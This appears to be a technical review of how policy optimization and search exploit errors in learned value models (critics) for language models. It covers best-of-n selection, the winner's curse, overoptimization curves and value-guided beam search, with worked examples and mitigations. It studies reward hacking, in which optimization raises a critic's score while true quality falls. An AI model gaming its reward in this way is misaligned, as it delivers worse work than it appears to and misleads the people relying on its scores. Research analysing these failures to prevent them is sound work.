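# Exploitation of Learned Value Functions by Policy Optimization and Search in Language Models

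## What a value model predicts and what it means to exploit it

Reinforcement learning improves a system by rewarding outcomes, which tend to come late. A chess game has no result before its last move, and nobody can mark a mathematical solution until it reaches an answer. A value function gives the average reward still to come from each intermediate position. Nobody can calculate it exactly for chess or for text, so engineers train a neural network to predict it. In work on language models, researchers call this network a value model, value network or critic. Developers use it in training to judge which words to reinforce, and in search to choose among candidate texts.

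Critics make mistakes, and optimization tends to find them. A procedure that seeks high predictions will find both promising text and text that the critic overrates, and the prediction alone cannot distinguish the two. Experiments have only partly answered how often optimization favors overrated text and whether training the critic differently would help.

### Text as a sequence of choices

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, and a sampler draws one. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), a study of critics in mathematical reasoning, describes this in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. The action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the language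 model that supplies the probabilities. The current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix, so the only randomness is in the policy's choice of tokens.

The reward is zero after every token except the last, when the whole response receives its score. The return from a prefix, which is the sum of all later rewards, is therefore the final score. Many other applications of reinforcement learning discount later rewards. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that people training language models leave out discounting because they are optimizing the complete response rather than individual tokens.

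The true value of a prefix s under a policy π is the expected return when π writes the rest:

V(s) = E[G | s, π]

where G is the return. Suppose a model has written half a solution to a competition problem. An experimenter feeds that half back to the model 100 times, lets it finish each time, and finds that 30 of the finished solutions reach the correct answer. The true value is 0.3. Strictly speaking 0.3 is an estimate, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 0.046. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations per reasoning step as their ground truth, which keeps the standard error at or below about 0.03. Text makes this kind of measurement possible because a model can restart from any prefix, a luxury that most environments in reinforcement learning do not offer.

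The value of 0.3 depends on both the prefix and the policy. A stronger model might correctly finish 80 of 100 solutions from the same prefix. We also cannot tell from the 0.3 whether the prefix contains a mistake, because the reasoning so far may be correct and the remaining steps hard.

A critic replaces the 100 continuations with a single pass through a network that reads the prefix and outputs a number. If it outputs 0.7 for the half-finished solution, the critic error (prediction minus true value) is +0.4, so the critic overestimates the prefix's value.

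### The squared-error objective and its ideal solution

Developers commonly start the critic from a copy of the language model and swap the output layer over the vocabulary for one that produces a single number at each token. They then let the policy write responses, score them, and fit the number at every prefix to the return that followed. The usual loss is the mean squared error (MSE), which Kazemnejad and colleagues write as

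L(φ) = E[ (1/T) Σₜ ½ (V̂(sₜ) − Gₜ)² ]

Here V̂ is the critic with parameters φ, T is the number of tokens in the response, and the expectation is over responses from the current policy.

No training example carries the label 0.3. Every response that passes through the half-finished solution ends in a 1 or a 0. The best prediction is nevertheless 0.3, as a short calculation shows. Let p be the probability of success from a prefix and v the critic's output. The expected loss at that prefix is

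½ [ p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² ] = ½ (v − p)² + ½ p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on v, and the term before it is zero only when v = p. For the half-finished solution, an output of 0.3 gives an average loss of 0.105 and an output of 0.7 gives 0.185. No critic can get below 0.105, because the outcome is uncertain. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, with a final reward of 0 or 1 and no discounting, the ideal critic outputs the probability of success.

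A discount factor below one would shrink a prefix's value according to how many tokens remained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward is a learned quality score, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the critic's target also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The critic therefore predicts an expected score, which can't be read as a probability.

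Cross-entropy, the main alternative to squared error, has the same ideal solution for 0/1 outcomes, as Han, Hu and Liu (2026) point out in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. Any difference in how well the two losses resist exploitation must therefore come from the errors that imperfect critics make.

Trained critics can predict returns well overall and still be poor at ranking different continuations of the same problem. In experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, the critics explained 70 to 90% of the variance in returns. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the critic for their 7-billion-parameter model identified the step with the highest true value at close to the rate of chance for most of training. Measurements by Li and colleagues suggest an explanation. After 256 tokens, their critic had an AUC (the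 probability that a randomly drawn success scores above a randomly drawn failure) of 0.958 across problems, largely because it recognized which problems were hard. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUC was near chance at that point and rose to 0.84 at 4,096 tokens.

### Reward models, verifiers and process reward models

Several other networks and programs also attach scores to text, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

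| Scorer | What it reads | What the score means | Where the training targets come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A finished response | Correct or incorrect | Usually none: it applies an answer key or runs tests |
| Reward model | A finished response | Quality, as a stand-in for the real goal | Usually human comparisons between responses |
| Process reward model | A response up to the end of a step | Whether the step is correct | Labels for individual steps |
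| Critic | Any prefix | Expected final reward under the policy | Outcomes of the policy's own responses |

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the reward model stays frozen during reinforcement learning, while the critic trains along with the policy. Lambert describes a model similar to the critic, the outcome reward model, which predicts at every token whether the final answer will be right. The outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled responses, whereas a critic's targets change as the policy changes.

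Process reward models cause the most confusion. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a process reward model should judge the current step, while a value model should predict the final outcome. But human labels for steps are expensive, so many developers label each step by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach a correct answer. A process reward model trained on these labels is in effect a value model. *SCAN* (2025) explains that it estimates the chance that the "completer", the language model that wrote the continuations, will succeed from that step. The completer may not be the policy that later uses the score. *AgentPRM* (2025) explicitly defines its process reward as a value, the expected future success, and fits it with squared error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes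 that both definitions are in use.

The labelling rule also changes the target. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two common rules: a soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and a hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds. With eight continuations, the half-finished solution has an average soft label of 0.3, but its hard label is 1 with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94. A model that learned the hard labels perfectly would therefore predict about 0.94 for a solution that the policy completes correctly only 30% of the time.

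Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained to forecast, using 860,000 examples labelled from continuations, with a model trained to judge, using 264,000 human-labelled examples. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the forecasting model scored 40.1 and the judging model scored 56.5. The forecasting model was slightly better at picking one response out of eight, with 65.9% accuracy against 64.9%.

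### Two ways for a score to be wrong

A high score for bad text can have two sources. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses the terms proxy reward, for what training actually maximizes, and ground-truth reward, for what the developers want. With those terms the total error splits into two parts:

prediction − value under the ground truth = (prediction − value under the proxy) + (value under the proxy − value under the ground truth)

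The first bracket is critic error. The second is reward model error, which a perfect critic would reproduce. If a reward model gives 0.9 to essays that open by praising the question, a critic that predicts 0.9 after such an opening is right about its target, even if the essays are poor. If the critic also predicts 0.9 whenever a solution names a famous theorem, but those solutions receive 0.4, the critic is wrong. Training it on more continuations would correct its predictions for those solutions, but it would still predict 0.9 for essays that open with praise.

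Exploiting a value function means exploiting the critic's errors, so "true value" here means value under the reward that the critic is trained to predict. Verifiers make these errors easier to isolate, which makes mathematics and puzzles convenient places to study them. Even there, the proxy is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues found policies that reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, which checking only the answer does not detect.

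### A test for exploitation

Optimization exploits a critic when it raises the critic's score by moving toward text the critic overrates, without a matching rise in true value. Checking for this requires measuring, both before and after optimization, the critic's average prediction on the text the system produces or selects and the average true value of that text under the policy in use at the time. The rise in the score minus the rise in true value equals the growth in the critic's average error. Under exploitation, true value may fall, stay the same, or, in milder cases, rise more slowly than the score.

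An experiment by Han and colleagues clearly meets the test. They trained a small language model on Game24, a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four given numbers, to raise the score of a critic that they had stopped updating. Between iterations 250 and 1,500, the critic's score on the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80 in log-odds, where 3 already corresponds to a 95% chance of success. True success on the same batch fell from 78% to zero. In an otherwise identical run, they refitted the critic's output layer after every policy update, and the scores stayed in a realistic range. The case is extreme in that their model refines all its tokens together as continuous vectors, so the researchers could pass the critic's gradient directly into the policy, which is not possible with an ordinary model that samples discrete tokens.

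Random error in a critic is not enough to count as exploitation. If the errors average zero on the policy's ordinary text, the average score matches the average true value, however much of that text is sampled. Exploitation occurs only when some procedure favours high scores and positive errors accumulate in the text it keeps. The near-chance rankings that Kazemnejad and colleagues report therefore show that the critic is poor, but do not by themselves show that it is being exploited.

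Poor calibration, meaning disagreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates, can be harmless as well. If a critic halves every probability, 0.3 becomes 0.15 and 0.6 becomes 0.3, but a selector that keeps the higher of the two still makes the same choice. Li and colleagues compared nine versions of a critic from one training run. All of them separated successes from failures well, with AUCs from 0.913 to 0.965, but the best cut-off between the two groups ranged from 0.462 to 1.082, which is above the maximum possible probability. Poor calibration is harmless only when the order of the predictions is all that matters. An algorithm that adds predictions to rewards, or subtracts them, needs accurate values.

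Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without serving the real goal. If the critic is accurate, its score rises along with the value under the reward model, so the test above doesn't detect the failure. Detecting it requires a comparison with the real goal. The two categories merge when developers use the critic itself as the reward, because any error in the critic is then an error in the reward.

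### Three uses of a critic

That last arrangement is one of three ways to use a critic. When the critic serves as a baseline, the training algorithm subtracts its prediction from the observed reward, so a token gains probability only when the response turned out better than expected. When it serves as a stand-in for future outcomes, its prediction for a later prefix replaces a result not yet observed, which is called bootstrapping. When it serves as a selector or a reward, its prediction alone determines which text to keep or reinforce. Exposure to exploitation grows as the prediction replaces more of the observed outcome. A baseline replaces none of it, a stand-in replaces part, and a selector or reward replaces all of it.

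One network can serve several of these roles at once. Li and colleagues froze a critic and used it as both the baseline and the reward. For the 26.5 to 28.5% of training responses that hit the length limit before finishing, the critic's prediction replaced the missing outcome.

### Why optimization leads away from the training data

The squared-error loss is averaged over prefixes that the policy wrote while the critic was learning. Other prefixes don't contribute to the loss, so the critic's outputs for them are unchecked extrapolations. These outputs matter because optimization is meant to change the text the system produces, which can lead it to prefixes that were absent from the critic's training.

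Small changes to a policy compound over a long response. If an update makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), and text that was practically absent from the critic's training data can become common. Search has a similar effect without changing the policy, because it keeps only the few highest-scoring samples out of many, and unusual samples are scarce in the training data. Policy updates and search both favor text for which the critic predicts high value, including unfamiliar prefixes where its extrapolation is too high.

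Kazemnejad and colleagues saw signs of the underlying weakness in ordinary training. Their critic's error grew toward the later steps of a solution, and they suspect that early steps resemble the training data while later ones are too varied for the network to generalize. However, drift does not always ruin a critic. Li and colleagues followed a frozen critic through about 310 steps of policy training and found no significant decline in its ranking of right and wrong answers in any run that stayed healthy. Those runs used a reward that stopped increasing once the score passed a threshold. The exception was a run without the threshold, in which the policy almost stopped finishing its responses and the critic had to score what Li and colleagues call "a population it was never fitted on".

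## Best-of-n selection and the errors it picks out

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to use a critic to choose among responses. A language model independently writes n complete responses to one prompt, the critic scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. No weights change, so if the returned responses get worse as n grows, selection must be the cause.

A critic can score each response with its prediction at the last token. Developers more often use a reward model or a verifier model, which is a network trained to predict a verifier's verdict. The arithmetic is the same for all three. The true value of a complete response is the reward it earns.

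### Why the winner is overrated

Suppose the critic gives response i the score

Sᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ

where the true values V follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_V, and the errors ε follow an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_ε. The critic is unbiased, since its overestimates and underestimates cancel at every level of true value.

The scores then have mean μ and standard deviation √(σ_V² + σ_ε²). The winner's expected score is μ + m_n √(σ_V² + σ_ε²), where m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m_n is 1.77 for n = 16, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000.

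To find how much of that is real, take any response with score s. For normal variables, its expected true value is

E[V | S = s] = μ + (s − μ) σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_ε²)

Selection uses nothing but the scores, so the formula holds for the winner too. Substituting the winner's expected score gives

- expected true value of the winner = μ + m_n σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_ε²)
- expected error of the winner = m_n σ_ε² / √(σ_V² + σ_ε²)

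With both standard deviations equal to 1 and μ = 0, the numbers are:

| n | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Winner's error | Best true value among the n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. A response can score highest because it is good or because the critic overrates it, and the typical winner benefits from both. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) applies the term to best-of-n. With a noisier critic, error makes up more of the winner's score. If σ_ε doubles to 2, the winner of 100 has a true value of only 1.12 and an error of 4.49.

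In this model, the winner's true value keeps rising with more samples because it is proportional to m_n, which grows without limit, though slowly (it stays below √(2 ln n)). The score rises faster than the true value, so this is a mild form of exploitation.

The critic is unbiased among responses with the same true value, but it overestimates responses with the same high score on average, because positive errors are over-represented among them. An engineer who knew the standard deviations of the true values and the errors could correct this by halving every score's distance from the mean. The winner's corrected score would then match its true value on average, but the same response would still win because halving preserves the ranking. A critic whose predictions already matched average outcomes at every score for each prompt would need no correction.

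### A flaw in one response in a hundred

The Gaussian model spreads errors evenly over all responses. Suppose instead that the critic is accurate except on one response in 100, which contains something it badly overrates, such as a confident appeal to a theorem that does not apply. The critic gives these responses a score of 0.95, although their true value is 0.1, and it scores no other response above 0.9.

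Best-of-n selects a flawed response whenever the n samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. To plot true value against n as well, we can assume that the ordinary responses have true values spread uniformly between 0 and 0.9.

| n | Chance that a flawed response wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
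| 16 | 14.9% | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 92.4% | 0.95 | 0.16 |

A single random response has an average true value of 0.45. As n increases, the score of the selected response rises throughout, but its true value peaks at about 0.75 when n = 10 and then falls. By n = 256, selection does far worse than picking at random.

The problem would hardly show up in ordinary evaluation, because the critic's average error over all responses is 0.0085 and it ranks about 98% of randomly drawn pairs correctly.

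### Only the order of the scores matters

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, a study of reward models, use an identity that covers both examples. Rank all the responses a model might write to a prompt by score, and let u be a response's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Let Q(u) be the average true value at position u. All n samples fall below position u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's position has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and its expected true value is

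V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

Best-of-n selection depends only on how the critic ranks the responses. Taking logarithms, squaring positive scores or passing them through a sigmoid doesn't change which response is selected. In log-odds, for instance, the flawed response scores 2.94 and the best ordinary response 2.20, so the flawed one still wins. A critic that can only output numbers between 0 and 1 is therefore no safer under best-of-n than one with an unbounded output, if both rank responses identically. A different training loss helps only if it changes which responses rank highest.

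Two kinds of adjustment can change which response best-of-n selects. Rounding or clipping scores can create ties, and clipping at 0.85 would make the flawed response tie for first place with good ones. An adjustment that differs between responses, such as a penalty for unfamiliar text, can reorder them.

The identity also implies that best-of-n draws its winner mostly from the top 1/n of the ranking. Gui and colleagues show that if two scorers agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ, their results differ by at most the range of the reward times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. A flaw that affects one response in 10,000 has a 2.5% chance of appearing among 256 samples, so an experiment that stops at 256 would almost certainly miss it.

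### When more samples make the choice worse

True value can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-ranked responses are worse on average than some lower-ranked ones. Gui and colleagues prove this, then ask which errors produce such a reversal when true values are bounded and the errors are independent of them.

As n grows, the true value of the response that best-of-n selects depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A response can get an extreme score because its true value is high or because its error is very large. With Gaussian errors, each additional unit of error reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a high true value becomes the more likely explanation and the selected response approaches the best possible one. With Laplace errors, each additional unit reduces the probability by the same factor, and the true value levels off.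 With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student-t errors, a huge error is barely less likely than a slightly smaller one. An extreme score then carries almost no information about the response's true value, and the quality of the selected response returns towards that of a random pick.

In simulations by Gui and colleagues with n up to 512, true value rose and then fell for Student-t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom it rose throughout, although according to the theory it must eventually fall. A rising curve therefore does not establish that selection is safe beyond the largest n tested.

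Heavy-tailed errors alone bring the winner's true value back to average. It falls below average, as in the example of the flaw, only if errors are larger on bad responses. Gui and colleagues prove that even Gaussian errors can push it below average. If the spread of the errors depends on the true value, then as n grows, the winner's true value approaches the value where the spread is largest. In one simulated case where best-of-n failed, the scorer still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

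Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar condition for tasks with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose both groups have Gaussian scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. At small n the means dominate, and at large n the standard deviations do, because the maximum of a wider distribution climbs faster. If correct responses have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls. The two maxima meet at roughly

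n* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ]

This number is very sensitive to the spreads. With means one unit apart and σ_c = 1, it is about 7 if σ_w = 1.5 and about 3,000 if σ_w = 1.25. Yano and colleagues treat it as an approximate scale for the best n rather than its exact value.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a general limit on the scorer's error on the winning response. Best-of-n can make any particular response at most n times more likely, because a response must be among the n samples to win. If ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its average absolute error on the winner to √(n ε²). In the example of the flaw, ε² is about 0.0072, so the limit at n = 64 is 0.68, and the actual error is 0.40.

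Huang and colleagues use this to bound how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

C/n + √(n ε²)

where C is large if the better policy relies on responses that the model rarely writes. The C/n term shrinks because more samples give more chances of a good response, while the error term grows. They also construct cases in which the shortfall really does grow like √(n ε²), with the errors placed on responses the model rarely writes. This doesn't contradict the Gaussian model, where more samples always help. The bound describes the worst arrangement of errors for a given ε², and the Gaussian model is a kinder one.

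Theorists disagree about how many times the curve can turn. Khalaf and colleagues state that it turns at most once for any bounded true reward. That seems too strong. Suppose the only correct responses are those between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of score and those in the top 0.001%. Best-of-n is then right about 86% of the time at n = 20, 10% at n = 10,000 and almost always at n = 1,000,000, so the curve turns twice. This is consistent with the theorem of Gui and colleagues, which limits the curve only to no more turns than Q. When Q has a single peak, the two results agree, and a developer can safely stop increasing n at the first decline.

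### Measured curves

The experiments below scored responses with verifier models and reward models, not with critics taken from policy training. Most of the reward models learned from comparisons between responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun) explains that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt fits the data equally well. Such a constant does not change which response best-of-n selects, so the shapes of the curves should carry over to critics. The value of n at which a curve turns will probably differ, because a critic learns from the outcomes it has to predict, on the policy's own responses, whereas many of these reward models learned general human preferences and then had to pick out correct answers.

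The earliest of these results also used the scoring model most like a critic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier to judge solutions to grade-school math problems. When the verifier chose the best solution to each problem, accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400 and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They settled on 100 solutions per problem, which captured most of the benefit. Taking a vote among the final answers of the top-ranked solutions raised accuracy further, and with 100 solutions it worked best to count only the top three to five.

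Human judgments are too expensive for measuring quality across many levels of optimization, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model. They used it to label the training data for smaller proxy reward models and to measure the true quality of what the proxies selected. Too much optimization against a proxy eventually lowered the gold score, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Larger policies gained less from the optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was very similar across policy sizes. The design shows how a learned scorer fails to match the source of its labels, a problem that also applies to critics. However, the gold model is also a neural network and may miss some of the same errors as the proxies.

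Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design with 12,600 responses per prompt and proxies of only 44 million parameters. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with 25% label noise. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell. In others, selecting by the proxy lowered the gold score from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

Training the proxy reward model on more data increases the gain from best-of-n selection, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports curves for proxy reward models with 600 million parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 8,192 responses per prompt. The largest gain in gold score at any n grew roughly as a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The gold scores also departed from a normal distribution,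 particularly in the tails, which is a reason to distrust Gaussian formulas at large n.

Huang and colleagues measured correctness directly. They drew about 20,000 responses per prompt from several small language models and selected among 8,192 of them with four reward models. On GSM8K, the benchmark of grade-school problems that Cobbe and colleagues introduced, accuracy changed as follows relative to a single response:

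| Language model | OASST (1.4B) | Gemma-RM (2B) | Llama-RM (3B) | ArmoRM (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Phi-3-small | −3% | +1% | +6% | +6% |
| Mistral-7B | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |

Across all the tasks, including harder mathematics and college-level questions, selecting with the OASST reward model lowered accuracy in nine of 11 combinations of model and task, though several of the changes are within the margin of error. Selecting with the other three reward models raised accuracy in all 11. These results are for one large n, so accuracy may have been higher at a smaller n even where it improved. Still, a reasonably good reward model can improve accuracy when selecting from thousands of responses.

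Gui and colleagues also found that failures were uncommon. They used four reward models to select among up to 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter model to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none of the accuracy curves showed a statistically supported fall as n increased. When they were given only the answer, the accuracy of one reward model's selections peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256.

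They then tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-ranked eighth of responses was worse than average, and all six were in code generation. Selecting with three of these reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, lowered accuracy from n = 2 onward, and by 8 to 17 points at n = 32. But 32 responses can reveal only common flaws. Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more, which makes accuracy fall at large n.

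### Choosing less greedily

If the very top of the ranking is unreliable, the crudest remedy is to cap n. Gui and colleagues chose caps using half of their data and tested them on the other half. Across all 65 combinations, the caps raised accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with best-of-32, but in the six with an unreliable top they raised it by 9 points. Setting a cap this way requires responses with known outcomes. Yano and colleagues avoid that requirement by fitting two Gaussians to the unlabelled scores, treating the one with the higher mean as the distribution of correct responses' scores, and stopping once n passes the estimated n*. Their rule beat ordinary best-of-n on the datasets where accuracy would otherwise have fallen.

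Soft best-of-n draws one of the n responses at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). A small λ makes all responses almost equally likely, and a very large λ recovers best-of-n. Unlike best-of-n, the method depends on the size of the scores, so rescaling them changes the result. In a simulation where Khalaf and colleagues made the top 5% of scores misleading, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a smaller benefit for robots when it tested soft selection among 75 candidates scored by a verifier model, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks and avoiding safety violations.

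Other methods penalize unfamiliar responses because a scorer is most likely to be extrapolating on them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtracts an uncertainty estimate from each score. In its experiments, the performance of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, while the penalized version kept improving. Averaging several scorers also changes the ranking.

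Cautious selection can reduce gains when the scorer is good. Huang and colleagues designed a selection rule that limits how strongly a high score can favour any response, and proved that its guarantee does not weaken as n grows. With Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the rule turned a 12% loss into a 4% gain when OASST was the scorer, but reduced a 64% gain to 53% when ArmoRM was. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) judges selection by how often the chosen response wins a comparison rather than by its average reward. It proves that a variant of best-of-n eliminates reward hacking, but says the variant may be too conservative in practice.

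## Value-guided beam search and repeated selection

Best-of-n selection scores responses only once they are complete. Value-guided beam search scores partial responses while the language model is still writing, drops the low-scoring ones and has the model continue the others. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) points out that the scorer therefore influences generation as well as the final choice.

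### The algorithm

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe a common version, in which the model writes one reasoning step at a time:

1. The language model samples K opening steps for the prompt.
2. The critic scores each of the K prefixes.
3. The search keeps the b highest-scoring prefixes and discards the rest.
4. The model samples K/b continuations of each surviving prefix, which makes K prefixes again.
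5. The search repeats 2 to 4 until the surviving prefixes are complete.

The beam width, b, is the number of prefixes kept after each selection. The model can also extend prefixes by a single token or by a chunk of fixed length. Longer chunks mean fewer selections, and if one chunk contains the entire response and b = 1, the procedure is best-of-n with n = K.

The method dates from two papers of 2017 on translation and image captioning. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, used a scoring rule that mixes the critic's prediction v with the probability of the prefix under the language model:

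score = w v + (1 − w) (log-probability of the prefix) / t

Here t is the length of the prefix in tokens and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The likelihood term favours likely text, which limits how far the search departs from the model's usual output. Searches on mathematical problems often use only the critic's prediction (w = 1).

Suppose b = 2, K = 4 and every solution has three steps. The critic overrates opening B, which uses a theorem that does not apply. The true values below apply when the language model finishes each prefix without search.

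| Prefix | True value | Critic's score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |
| B | 0.10 | 0.80 | yes |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | no |
| D | 0.20 | 0.25 | no |
| A, continuation 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | no |
| A, continuation 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | no |
| B, continuation 1 | 0.12 | 0.82 | yes |
| B, continuation 2 | 0.08 | 0.75 | yes |

After two rounds, both survivors descend from B. The model now writes two endings for each, and the chance that at least one of the four is correct is 34% (1 − 0.88² × 0.92²). Finishing A, B, C and D once each would have taken the same 12 reasoning steps and produced at least one correct solution 78% of the time.

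### Why errors compound

Selection begins early, when the critic has the least text to judge. After 256 tokens, the critic that Li and colleagues measured ranked attempts at the same problem with close to chance accuracy. The search cannot return to a discarded prefix, so early mistakes are permanent. If each round keeps at least one good prefix with probability 0.95, independently of the other rounds, the chance that a good prefix survives is 60% after ten rounds and 21% after 30.

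In practice, a critic's errors are correlated across rounds because it scores the whole prefix each time, including whatever misled it before. An overrated prefix therefore tends to keep its advantage, which it would probably lose at the next scoring if the errors were random and independent. In the worked run, the mistaken theorem raises the scores of B and of both its continuations by about 0.7. Because all the descendants of an overrated prefix inherit the error, they can fill the beam, leaving even a perfect verifier at the end with only bad solutions to choose from.

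Repeated selection also changes the output distribution far more than best-of-n does for the same amount of generated text. A search that keeps one prefix and samples four continuations at each of ten steps makes a best-of-4 selection at every step, which can make a continuation at most four times more likely. Over ten steps, a complete response can become up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times more likely. Best-of-4 on whole responses also generates 40 steps, but it selects only once, so it can make a response at most four times more likely.

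People use beam search because it can find good solutions that the model would rarely write unaided. If a solution needs ten steps that each have a probability of one in four, the model will write it about once in a million attempts, but a search with a good scorer can find it quickly. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the theoretical guarantees for beam search and best-of-n. The guarantees for best-of-n depend on the probability of the whole best response, which can shrink exponentially with length. For the paper's version of beam search, the main term depends on the probability of the least likely token in that response.

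The same power leads the search to prefixes that were almost absent from the critic's training data. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for best-of-n limits the average error on the selected response to twice the critic's root-mean-square error under best-of-4, and to 1,024 times that error under the ten-round search. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1 anyway, so the larger limit rules out almost nothing.

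Sampling noise can mislead a search even without a critic. He and colleagues study a beam search that scores partial text by its probability under the language model, estimated from the share of N samples in which each token appears. A token with a true probability of one in ten million that turns up once in 156 samples gets an estimate of 1/156. When the vocabulary is large enough, such tokens can displace the tokens of the best response. He and colleagues construct a case in which every token of the best response has a probability of 2%, so each turns up about three times in 156 samples, yet the search loses the best response at least half the time. Their proof requires a vocabulary of far more than six million entries, which no ordinary tokenizer has, although the number of possible reasoning steps is much larger. To prevent this failure, they ignore tokens whose estimated probability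 falls below a threshold.

### The overestimation lemma

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ask how wide a beam can get before it lowers accuracy. They analyse one round of selection among n candidates. One candidate is correct, with true quality μ_c, and the other n − 1 are incorrect, each with a lower true quality μ_w, so the gap is Δ = μ_c − μ_w. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

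The lemma applies the winner's curse to the incorrect candidates. The highest of their n − 1 scores has an expected value of about

μ_w + σ √(2 ln(n − 1))

while the correct candidate gets only one draw and has an expected score of μ_c. The incorrect candidates' advantage from having many draws outgrows the gap once n exceeds

n̂ = 1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² )

Dalal and colleagues call n̂ the maximum useful number of candidates. In their experiments, a beam of width k produces k² candidates per round, so the maximum useful width is √n̂, rounded down. Both limits are very sensitive to the quality of the scorer. When the gap equals the noise, n̂ is 2.6 and the maximum useful width is 1, but they rise to 91 and 9 when the gap is three times the noise.

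The lemma is sound, but it does not show that selection does harm beyond n̂. With Δ = σ and n = 16, far above the limit of 2.6, the correct candidate gets the highest score about 26% of the time, whereas a random pick would find it 6% of the time. The correct candidate's chance of scoring highest falls as n grows because every added candidate in the model is incorrect. Dalal and colleagues call this the hardest case and treat their limit as conservative.

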